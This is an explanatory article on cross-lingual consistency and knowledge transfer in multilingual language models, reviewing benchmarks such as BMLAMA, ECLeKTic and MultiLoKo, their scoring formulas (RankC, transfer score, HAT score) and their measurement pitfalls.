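# Cross-lingual consistency of factual knowledge in multilingual language models

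## Why one model can answer the same question differently in two languages

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that has learned from text in many languages and can reply in any of them. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages. For example, Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, a fact that appears widely on the German-language web but rarely elsewhere. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) use this example in *ECLEKTIC* to explain why they built a test of multilingual models. They expect a modern model to name Meister easily when asked in German, but think it may struggle when asked in another language. They present this as an illustration, not a measured result.

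German is the source language for this fact, meaning the language in which it mainly appears in the training text. Any other language used to ask about it is a target language. A model shows cross-lingual transfer when it gives Meister's name in Hindi after training on text that mentions it mainly in German.

Transfer and consistency are easy to confuse. A model that names the same wrong actor in twelve languages is consistent but has not transferred any correct knowledge. A model can also be right about the capital of France in both German and Hindi without any transfer, because the fact appeared many times in its training data in each language. Goldman and colleagues therefore looked for facts that are covered much more in some languages than in others.

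A model that can answer in one language with facts learned in another gives people access to more information. Speakers of languages with little text online have the most to gain, but English speakers gain too, because much of what people write in Hindi, Indonesian or German has no English counterpart.

Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and a search in Hindi may return different pages from a search in German. To rule out this effect, researchers ask closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search or supplied documents. These questions test only the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from its trained weights.

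### Facts, tone and values

Models' tone and the values they express also vary by language. *Claude’s values across models and languages*, Anthropic's July 2026 study of its own models, covered 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks in 20 languages. With task, topic and users' values held constant, three Claude models expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a standard personality questionnaire 30 times in each language, according to Digital Trends' summary of their paper in *Royal Society Open Science*. Scores varied by language, but the study could not separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design or how the translated statements came across.

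There is no single correct degree of warmth, and Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation is desirable. It gives the example of a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each show Claude an identical business plan. Claude's replies could lead them to judge the plan differently, even if everything it told them was true. The question about Brad Pitt, however, has a factual answer, so a Hindi reply and a German reply agree if both name Meister and disagree if only one does, regardless of their tone.

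The two kinds of variation may still share causes. Anthropic suspects that uneven training data causes the shifts in values, but has not shown this. The company also reports that Claude's knowledge differed across languages in its own evaluations, so the factual problem persists in recent models.

### From training text to an answer

Parametric knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training. The network processes a very large body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Training then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to make the actual continuation a little more probable. Facts get into the weights as a by-product. After enough German sentences about Pitt's German voice, the network assigns a high probability to Meister's name in similar German sentences. Pretraining doesn't directly reward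 the network for producing the same name in a Hindi sentence. If the network does produce it, that is because the two languages share the same weights and some of what the network learned from German text carried over.

A language's resource level is the amount of training text it has. Anthropic says that some languages have far more than others, and that the mix of text may also differ, with professional writing overrepresented in some languages. Resource level describes a language as a whole, whereas a source language is specific to a fact, so a fact's source language may not be the one with the most text. English has more text than German in most training sets, but it is still a target language for the fact about Meister.

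Before the network processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces. A common word may be a single token, while a rare name usually splits into several subword pieces. Developers generally build the vocabulary by frequency, so a language with plenty of text gets many long pieces of its own and a language with little text gets short ones, sometimes single bytes. In the standard UTF-8 encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three, so a tokenizer that falls back on bytes needs three tokens for one Hindi character.

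Whether two languages can spell a name with the same tokens also depends on their scripts. "Tobias Meister" can consist of identical tokens in a German, an English and an Indonesian sentence. In Japanese the name is written トビアス・マイスター, which shares no letters with the German spelling. Subword overlap is the share of a tokenizer's vocabulary that two languages have in common, and it is higher for German and English than for German and Japanese.

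The network turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer updates every vector using information from the other tokens it can access. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for every question, while its weights stay fixed after training.

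The German and Japanese versions of the Pitt question use different tokens, and their answers must too. Both could still arrive at Meister in several ways. The weights may store the association in a form that does not depend on language, or the network may in effect translate from German while it computes the Japanese answer. Goldman and colleagues identify these two ways a model could share knowledge between languages. The weights may instead store the association separately for each language, which requires enough Japanese text about Meister for the model to learn it.

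The last layer leads to a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here t is the token, the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable tokens. The system then either takes the most probable token or samples one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it.

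Suppose a model is choosing between only two answers. In German, it gives Meister a probability of 0.55 and another voice actor 0.45, while in Italian these figures are reversed. If the model always picks the more probable answer, it will give different names in the two languages, even though each probability differs by only ten percentage points.

Suppose instead that the figures are 0.55 and 0.45 in both languages and that the model samples its answers. One draw in each language will produce two different names with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, or about half the time. Two draws in German alone would differ just as often. A single pair of mismatched answers is therefore weak evidence that language affects the answer, and interpreting it requires knowing how often the model gives different answers within one language.

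### Possible causes of a divergent answer

Suppose that a model answers "Tobias Meister" in German and gives another name in Hindi. At least six explanations are available:

- The fact never entered the weights in a form that Hindi can use, because training tied Meister's name to German wordings alone.
- The weights hold the fact in a usable form, but the Hindi question fails to retrieve it.
- The network retrieves the fact and then loses it on the way to the output, where it has to produce Hindi words.
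- The model leans towards Meister in both languages but is less certain in Hindi, so a rival name sometimes wins the draw.
- The German and Hindi sources contradict each other, and the model reproduces each version in its own language.
- The translated question means something slightly different, and the second name is a reasonable answer to that other question.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and the two answers may look the same whichever is responsible, but the remedies differ. If the model hasn't stored the fact in a form it can use in Hindi, it probably needs further training. If the fact is stored but the Hindi question doesn't retrieve it, a better prompt may be enough. If the sources conflict, making the answers consistent means picking one version over the other, which isn't obviously an improvement. If the translation is faulty, the model doesn't need to change.

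In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but fails to produce it. One approach is to vary the prompt. Goldman and colleagues found that a model did better when the prompt named the language associated with the relevant knowledge, which suggests that for some questions the model had already stored the fact. I don't think this evidence is decisive, because such a hint also helps with guessing. A prompt that says the relevant text is in Hebrew narrows the range of plausible names even for a model that never learned the fact.

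Sampling the model's answer many times in each language can help show whether lower certainty explains a different answer. If Meister is the most frequent answer in both languages, but by a smaller margin in Hindi, the model has not switched to a different answer. If one other name is consistently the most frequent answer in Hindi, lower certainty alone is a poor explanation.

Of the causes of inconsistency, translation has the least to do with the model, and it is easy to underrate. If the Pitt question left out the words "in German films", an Italian reader would reasonably take it to be about Pitt's Italian voice. The annotators who checked the questions for Goldman and colleagues changed a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor* to specify the Israeli adaptation, and in another question they explained that Ambev is a Brazilian brewing company. They also removed questions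 that could not be translated, such as those about the meaning of a particular word. Without such checks, a test will count some translation errors as errors by the model.

The answers need as much care as the questions, because a person or program must decide which answers are equivalent before anyone can measure how often a model gives different answers in different languages. Meister's name in Japanese script has to count as the same answer as the German spelling, and a date in one calendar has to match its equivalent in another.

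## Measuring whether answers agree across languages

The simplest measure of cross-lingual consistency is the share of questions on which a model gives equivalent answers in two languages. To use it, a researcher must first decide which answers count as equivalent. Consistency differs from accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly. If each question has only one correct answer, a model that is always right in both languages is also perfectly consistent, but a model that is always wrong may give equivalent wrong answers in the two languages or different ones.

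The earliest measure mixed the two. In 2020 Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues built X-FACTR, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences in 23 languages, and tried it on mBERT, a small model that had learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. For each pair of languages they took the facts that mBERT got right in at least one language and computed the fraction it got right in both:

overlap = (facts right in both languages) / (facts right in at least one)

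Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) report in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* that the highest value for any language pair was only 34%, for English and Dutch. Even in this pair, mBERT could not produce in one language about two thirds of the facts it could produce in the other.

A model's accuracy in each language limits this overlap. If a model gets 40% of facts right in English and 10% in Dutch, the overlap cannot exceed 25%, even if it gets every one of those Dutch facts right in English too. Wrong answers don't count, so naming the same wrong city in both languages doesn't raise the overlap.

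### From shared correct answers to shared rankings

X-FACTR also had different numbers of questions in different languages, so each language pair had its own set of facts, and scores for different pairs were hard to compare. mLAMA, a larger collection in 53 languages, had the same problem. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, worked around it by dividing a model's accuracy in each language by mBERT's accuracy in English on the same facts. Qi and colleagues instead kept only the questions that existed in every language. Their benchmark, BMLAMA (Balanced Multilingual Language Model Analysis), comes in two versions. BMLAMA-17 has 6,792 questions in each of 17 languages, and BMLAMA-53 has 3,070 in each of 53. They acknowledge that its facts are probably more relevant to the Western world.

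Each BMLAMA question comes with about ten candidate answers. For "Steve Jobs worked for __" they include Apple, Nintendo, the BBC and Berlin. The model assigns a probability to every candidate, which puts the candidates in order, and a score called RankC compares the order in one language with the order in the other. For a question with N candidates:

score = Σ_j w_j × P@j, with w_j = exp(N − j) / Σ_k exp(N − k)

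The sums run from 1 to N. P@j is the fraction of the top j candidates that the two languages share. The weights w_j shrink by a factor of about 2.7 with each step down the ranking. RankC for a language pair is the average score over all questions.

Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the original language of *The Godfather* and three candidates. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose that the model, when asked in English, ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian. The score depends on its ranking in Spanish:

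| Ranking when asked in Spanish | P@1 | P@2 | P@3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English, Russian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Italian, Russian, English | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | about 0.88 |
| English, Italian, Russian | 0 | 1 | 1 | about 0.33 |

The correct answer is English, so in the second row the model is wrong in both languages but still scores 0.88. In the third row it is right in Spanish and scores 0.33. A measure of consistency should work this way, but it means that a high RankC is not a sign of knowledge.

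Two random rankings also have an expected RankC score above zero. Their top-j lists share a fraction j/N of their members on average, so the expected score is Σ_j w_j × j/N. This is about 0.16 with ten candidates and about 0.47 with three, so a benchmark's chance level depends on how many short candidate lists it contains.

BLOOM-3b, an open model with 3 billion parameters, had an average RankC of 25% on BMLAMA-17. This is very little agreement, since chance alone would give at least 16%. If the order below first place were random, a score of 25% would mean, roughly, that BLOOM-3b put the same candidate first in a little over a fifth of questions, compared with a tenth by guessing. Two older designs, XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, did somewhat better at 32%. Qi and colleagues call a language pair highly consistent at around 63% or more, because a pair whose first choices always match must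 score at least that much. A pair can also reach 63% without its first choices always matching, because agreement lower down the ranking adds to the score. If the lower ranks were random, a pair whose first choices always matched would score about 83%.

Model size made little difference to consistency. Average RankC was only 2 points higher in the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM than in the 560-million-parameter version, while accuracy was 5 points higher. Qi and colleagues took this as a hint that inconsistency might persist in very large models. But the largest model they tested had 7.1 billion parameters, so this older result can't settle what happens in systems with far more parameters and training text.

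They also describe RankC as independent of accuracy. The formula never uses the correct answer, but the scores still track accuracy. Average RankC and average accuracy rank their nine models in exactly the same order. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because when a model answers correctly in two languages, its top-ranked answers must match. Comparing models therefore requires a way to tell how much of a gain in consistency is due only to a gain in accuracy.

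### Holding accuracy fixed

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, propose a test for this. They wanted to know whether prompting a model to work through other languages made its answers more consistent than its higher accuracy alone would explain. They sorted every pair of answers into one of three groups: both right, one right, or both wrong. They measured how often answers agreed within each group under the old method, and applied those rates to the new method's mix of groups:

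expected consistency = Σ_s P_old(agree | s) × P_new(s)

Here s indexes the three groups. Suppose that under the old method both answers are right in 40% of pairs, only one is right in 30%, and both are wrong in 30%. If answers in these groups agree 100%, 0% and 30% of the time, overall consistency is 49%. If the new method changes the mix to 60%, 20% and 20% and the agreement rates stay the same, consistency rises to 66% because of accuracy alone. Only consistency above 66% needs another explanation.

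Diskind and colleagues found that consistency rose from 49.8% when the model answered directly in the language of the question to 74.1% when it combined answers reached through many languages. Given the gain in accuracy, the expected figure was 68.1%, so about 18 of the 24 points came with better accuracy and 6 did not. They report that the remaining 6 points are statistically significant, but each fact contributes many overlapping language pairs, so the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value.

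If every question has one correct answer and the grading is perfect, two right answers always agree and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one. Those 6 points of extra consistency can then only come from the third group, where both answers are wrong, because the model gives the same wrong answer in more languages. In practice, vague answers and grading errors also affect agreement in the other two groups. Diskind and colleagues value consistency in its own right because it makes a system more predictable for the software built on it. But when the errors match, someone who checks an answer by asking again in a second language gets no warning that it is wrong.

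*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a directional measure that gives no credit for shared errors. It computes the share of claims labeled correctly in English that the model also labels correctly in another language. Because English is the reference, the measure omits claims that the model labels correctly only in another language, such as Polish. The claims are either true or false, so random guessing in the second language would still score about 50%.

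### Comparing what the model might have said

All of these measures reduce the model's output in each language to a ranking or a single answer. Chatbots write free text, usually by sampling, so the next step was to compare many free-text answers.

In an early attempt, *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2024) used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were. The paper's motivating example was GPT-3.5's answers about which club Lionel Messi played for, which were Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish but Barcelona in Chinese and Japanese. The similarity scores are hard to interpret because even the reference answers, which were correct in all 12 languages, scored only 0.849, compared with 0.706 for GPT-3.5. Two different football clubs may also have fairly similar vectors,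 so a contradiction could look like partial agreement.

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, first converts each answer to a standard English form and counts how often each one occurs. He then compares the two sets of frequencies, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. With M as the average of P and Q, this is

distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

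The sums run over all the answers. The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two languages have no answer in common. For the model that gave Tobias Meister a probability of 0.55 in German and 0.45 in Italian, the distance is only about 0.09, although its top answers differ. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the distance would be about 0.73.

Manev asked four models released in 2025 (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick) about seven kinds of fact in six languages. He drew ten answers per question at each of two temperatures, picking one of five wordings at random each time. The average distance between answers in two languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. The distance varied more by kind of fact than by language pair, averaging 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religion and 0.41 for occupation.

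Some of the distance in these figures reflects different choices among correct answers, because Manev chose kinds of fact that can have several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship. Sampling noise may also contribute, since ten samples are few. For a question with two nearly equally likely answers, two batches of ten drawn in the same language would differ by about 0.15 on average. Because the pattern held at both temperatures, Manev argues that it is more than sampling noise. Comparing two batches within each language would show how much of the distance is noise.

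### What recent models score

Evidence from these measures suggests that models from 2025 and 2026 still give inconsistent answers across languages, though most of it comes from small and medium-sized systems. In the study by Diskind and colleagues, the baseline agreement rate was 49.8%, meaning that two direct answers to the same question agreed only half the time. They tested several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge.

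Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.1 families. TriviaRoomQA-Multi, the multilingual part of their benchmark, has 3,300 four-option quiz questions in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French and 45% to 47% in the other four languages. The larger models were more accurate overall, but several above 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. Mosolova and Seddah also report that some models answer the same question inconsistently.

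However, accuracy by language is only indirect evidence of consistency. If a model's accuracy differs between two languages, some of its answers must differ too, but equal accuracy doesn't show whether the answers agree. Llama-3.1-70B scored 58% in both German and Spanish. It could have done so by choosing the same option every time, or by answering just 16% of the questions correctly in both languages and the rest correctly in only one.

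The languages in this test are also closely related and share an alphabet, so the test probably understates the problem for a user who switches between languages like English and Hindi. None of these three studies includes the strongest commercial models of 2026.

### Disagreement without a change of language

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, built mParaRel to measure how often a model's answer changes with the wording within one language. For each of 46 languages, it contains about nine ways of expressing each kind of fact, such as "Albert Einstein was born in __" and "Albert Einstein is originally from __". They counted how often a model gave the same answer for two such sentences.

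When a sentence was reworded in the same language, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa each gave consistent answers 43% of the time on average across languages, so rewording changed the answer more often than not. Removing the full stop at the end of the sentence raised mBERT's consistency from 46% to 51% in simplified Chinese and lowered it from 55% to 52% in Japanese. These are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but any cross-lingual figure still needs a same-language baseline.

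The Japanese result also shows that a model can look consistent because it knows very little. For Japanese prompts, mBERT often gave the same common word whatever the wording, so it reached 52% consistency without the full stop but only 15% accuracy. When Fierro and Søgaard counted only agreement on correct answers, Japanese dropped to 10% and became one of the least consistent languages.

### Faulty questions

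Most older benchmarks consist of templates. A program translates "[X] was born in [Y]" once and then inserts the names, which works poorly in languages where nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence. *Fair Fact-Checking*, which takes its claims from BMLAMA, notes that the Polish versions contain "z Bułgaria", which leaves the country in its dictionary form although the grammar requires a different ending. The native speakers who reviewed mParaRel for Fierro and Søgaard judged 16% of the translated templates wrong on average and amended another 20%.

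Evidence is mixed on how much ungrammatical prompts affect the results. Kassner and colleagues compared their machine-translated templates with manual ones that respected gender and inflection in 14 languages, and the machine translations scored one percentage point higher. Fierro and Søgaard's corrections also changed the results little. But in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) translated whole sentences instead of filling in templates, and a Llama-2 model then retrieved significantly more facts in most of the nine languages they tried, four of them Slavic.

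A likely reason is that the earlier studies used mBERT and similar models and restricted them to a list of suitable answers, which reduces the effect of bad grammar. Semenov and Sennrich tested a model that writes text from left to right, as chatbots do, so their result probably applies better to current systems. It implies that part of the gap between English and heavily inflected languages in mLAMA comes from bad grammar in the questions. BMLAMA inherits many of these questions, so its scores probably contain some of the same error.

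Translation errors that change a question's meaning should be treated differently from bad grammar. The annotation scheme in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates major errors, which change the meaning or can mislead, from minor ones, which largely preserve it. A minor error may make a fact harder to retrieve, but a question with a major error should be removed from the test.

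A fluent translation can still get a name wrong. Diskind and colleagues describe a Japanese question about which company built the Preconsa district. When told to translate the question into English, the model read the Japanese spelling as "Prikon" and replied that it could find no information about it. When allowed to choose a language, it picked Spanish, recovered the original spelling and named the company, Promotora de Construcciones, S.A. The model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it from the transliterated name. It is debatable whether the model is at fault, because several foreign names can have the same Japanese spelling.

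### Faulty grading

Multiple-choice questions remove the need to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, which is partly why Mosolova and Seddah use them. Manev rejects them because they test recognition rather than recall. A model might pick Meister's name from four options in Hindi but be unable to produce it in answer to an open question. Guessing also creates agreement, since two random guesses among four options match a quarter of the time.

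When models answer freely, many studies check only the first token of the reply, but a model that starts with "New" may be about to write New York or New Delhi. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found many replies in which the first token was right but the full answer was wrong. They therefore graded complete answers from LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, and went back to measuring consistency by the overlap of correct answers instead of RankC. Consistency was again low, particularly between dissimilar languages.

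At this scale, another language model usually grades the complete answers. Diskind and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models under test. They checked 100 random examples by hand in various languages and found the judge's verdicts correct. This is good evidence of the judge's average accuracy, but weak evidence of its accuracy in any one language. If the examples were spread evenly over the 17 languages, each language would have about six, and a judge that made no mistakes on those six could still have a true error rate as high as 39% in that language (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

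Manev's pipeline uses GPT-5.1 to convert answers into standard English, and he warns that it may have converted some ambiguous ones wrongly. Answers about religion and occupation are an obvious concern. If a model answers "Catholicism" in Spanish and "Christianity" in Swedish, the two answers are compatible, but a strict conversion treats them as different and increases the measured distance. A lenient conversion hides real contradictions. If GPT-5.1 is stricter or less competent in Korean than in Spanish, its errors will look like differences in the tested model's knowledge, and only a separate check by speakers of each language can distinguish the two.

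## Measuring whether knowledge crosses from one language to another

A model may have learned the same fact separately in two languages, so a test of transfer needs facts that appear in the training data almost entirely in one language. Developers rarely publish their training data, which leaves researchers to guess which facts these are.

Goldman and colleagues used Wikipedia to guess which languages a model had seen a fact in. Their test, ECLeKTic, asks closed-book questions about articles that exist in only one of 12 language editions. In a Google Research post, they give the example of the Indonesian article on the Sarwadharma inscription, an artefact from eastern Java dated 1269.

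The dataset starts from 100 articles per language in the July 2023 Wikipedia, each with at least 200 characters, at least 100 views that year and no counterpart in the other 11 language editions. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Annotators then removed faulty questions and any about science or general knowledge, which left 384, including 64 from Hindi and only 16 from German. Translating these into the other 11 languages added 4,224 versions. The annotators checked the translations by way of English, because few people can compare, say, Hebrew with Korean.

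### Overall success and the transfer score

Goldman and colleagues report two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source language and a target language. The transfer score leaves out every question that the model got wrong in its source language, and gives the share of the rest that it also got right in the target language. The two are linked:

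overall success = source accuracy × transfer score

Dividing one published score by the other therefore gives the share of questions each model got right in the source language, shown in the last column.

| Model | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) | Implied source accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 62.3 | 56 |
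| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 22 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 38.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 12 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 | 9 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success because it knew more of the facts in the source language, though GPT-4o transferred a slightly larger share of what it knew. Both models still lost about a third of their correct answers when the language changed. In April 2025, Goldman and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an overall success of 52.6% and a transfer score of 77.0%. The small models' transfer scores are based on few questions. Olmo 2, for example, answered only about 36 of the 384 questions correctly in the source language.

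Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score varied widely by language pair. It was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, although the second figure comes from at most 16 questions. Facts transferred easily between languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which isn't related to the European ones. Transfer also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to the other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from elsewhere transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

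Goldman and colleagues also tested all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to about 72 billion parameters. The transfer score rose steeply up to 14 billion parameters but gained only about 7 more points between there and the largest model, while overall success kept rising. They concluded that the largest models mainly recall more facts in the source language and transfer nearly the same proportion of them.

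### Giving the model a hint

To find out where transfer fails, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. The last column of the table is again the ratio of the two scores.

| Added to the question | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) | Implied source accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 | 62.3 | 55 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 | 55 |
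| Name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 | 59 |
| Source language and title of the article | 47.4 | 75.8 | 63 |
| The passage itself, in the source language | 94.3 | 96.0 | 98 |

When the passage was in the prompt, the model could read it in one language and answer in another almost without error. From this, Goldman and colleagues infer that the difficulty lies in recalling a fact across languages. Giving the model the language name and the article title helped much more than general advice, which made no significant difference.

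Only part of the rise from 62.3% to 75.8% is evidence of facts that the model had stored but could not retrieve when asked in another language. As the last column shows, the title also raised accuracy in the source language by about 7 points, where there was no language barrier. Presumably the title narrowed down the topic, and it would have done the same for the translated questions. It also gave the original spelling of names that a translation may have obscured, as with the Japanese version of Preconsa.

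### Does a missing Wikipedia article mean missing training text?

ECLeKTic explicitly assumes that models saw information many times in a language if that language's Wikipedia has an article on it. If there is no article, it assumes that speakers of the language took little interest in the topic and that models saw little or nothing about it in that language. The second assumption is more doubtful. An Italian newspaper may have covered a Brazilian brewer that Italian Wikipedia ignores, and a correct Italian answer would then count as transfer even though the model had read the information in Italian. Such errors make transfer look better than it is.

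Goldman and colleagues checked their result with a second set of 964 questions about popular pages. For each Wikipedia edition, they took the 200 most-viewed articles of April 2023 that at least one other edition lacked, and asked about each only in the languages without an article. People write more about popular topics outside Wikipedia, so if stray exposure to such text explained the correct answers, transfer scores should have risen. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score did rise, from 65.0% to 67.8%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 60.8% to 56.8%, and the scores of all four small models fell too. The ranking of the eight models stayed the same. These results are reassuring about the choice of articles, but they can't establish what text any model was trained on.

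*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a larger benchmark, has 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote them from heavily visited Wikipedia pages on topics of mainly local interest, and translators put the non-English ones into English. Half the questions in each language come from the more visited of these pages and half from the less visited. Across 11 models, average accuracy was 24% on the more visited half and 21% on the less visited. Training sets usually include all of Wikipedia, not only its popular pages, so Hupkes and Bogoychev take this difference to suggest that Wikipedia may not be the main place where models learn these facts. If they are right, a missing article in one language's Wikipedia is weaker evidence than ECLeKTic assumes that models did not see the fact in that language.

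MultiLoKo has a weaker safeguard against double exposure, because a topic of local interest can still have an English article. Its evidence of incomplete transfer comes from comparing accuracy on questions in their original language with accuracy on the same questions in English, a difference that Hupkes and Bogoychev call the mother tongue effect. On average, accuracy was higher in the local language by 6.1 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Models usually do better in English, so the advantage of being asked in Swedish, for example, about a fact learned in Swedish must have outweighed the models' weaker Swedish.

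Hupkes and Bogoychev also measured the overlap of correct answers, as the X-FACTR study had done. For the best models, only 46% of the questions answered correctly in either the local language or English were answered correctly in both. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a reference answer, which lowers the figure. They warn against using these numbers to rank models by how well knowledge transfers between languages, because one model's English training text may have contained more of the local facts.

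The surest way to avoid this problem is to control a model's training data. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) note in *LiveCLKTBench* that ECLeKTic can't rule out leakage. They trained six small models on documents about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs and found average transfer scores of 57% to 75% on multiple-choice questions. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports 39.9% transfer from English to Persian when the training text contained nothing in Persian about the relevant people and things. Transfer was incomplete in both experiments, so ECLeKTic's main finding doesn't depend on Wikipedia being a good guide to what the training data contains in each language.

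### Why perfect transfer can score two thirds

In *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) object that the transfer score rises when a model becomes more accurate in the source language, even if its transfer has not changed.

The reason is that a model doesn't simply know or not know a fact. Ask it the same question ten times and it may be right in six. This fraction is its pass rate. Let s be the pass rate for a question in the source language and t the pass rate in a target language. If the model samples one answer in each language independently, both are right with probability s × t. Averaged over all questions, the transfer score is then

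transfer score = average of (s × t) / average of s

Suppose that transfer is perfect, so that t = s for every question. The transfer score is then the average of s² divided by the average of s. If the pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of s² is ∫₀¹ s² ds = 1/3 and the average of s is ∫₀¹ s ds = 1/2, so the score is (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. A third of the correct source answers appear to be lost, even though the model has the same pass rate on each question in both languages.

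The ceiling depends on the model's pass rates. If every question had a pass rate of 0.2 in both languages, a model with perfect transfer would score 20%, and at a pass rate of 0.9 it would score 90%. The proof assumes that the model samples its answers. If a system always takes the most probable token, identical probabilities in two languages give identical answers and the ceiling is 100%.

Bajpai and colleagues propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score instead. They ask each question ten times in each language, plot the target pass rate against the source pass rate, and fit a straight line through the origin, t = βs. The slope β is the HAT score. With ordinary least squares it is

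HAT = Σ (s × t) / Σ s²

The sums are over the questions. With perfect transfer, t equals s, so the score is 1, or 100%, however hard the questions are. A score of 0.8 means that a question with a 50% pass rate in the source language has an expected pass rate of 40% in the target language. A straight line may be too simple, but two more flexible fits gave almost the same ranking of models on ECLeKTic, with rank correlations of about 0.96.

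Size appears to help OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models much more on the transfer score than on the HAT score. The transfer score is 53.5% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 61.0% for the 120-billion-parameter model. Their HAT scores are 80.1% and 82.2%, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely.

| Model | Correct in target languages (%) | Transfer score (%) | HAT score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
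| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.8 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 29.4 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

The two formulas differ only in the denominator, so dividing the transfer score by the HAT score gives roughly the transfer score a model would get if its transfer were perfect. This ceiling is about 67% for GPT-OSS-20B and about 92% for Gemma 3 27B, although the two models answer a similar share of the target questions. Source accuracy alone can't explain the gap. Gemma 3 27B seems to get a question right nearly every time or hardly ever, whereas GPT-OSS-20B, in every language, often gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. A low transfer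 score can therefore come from uncertainty unrelated to language.

A model with a higher HAT score can still give users fewer correct answers. GPT-OSS-20B scores nearly 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this measure, but it answers only 18% of these questions correctly when asked in a target language, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Size, thinking and script

Bajpai and colleagues compared 20 model configurations on ECLeKTic and on two reasoning tests, MGSMv2 (grade-school math problems) and MMLU-ProX-Lite (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects).

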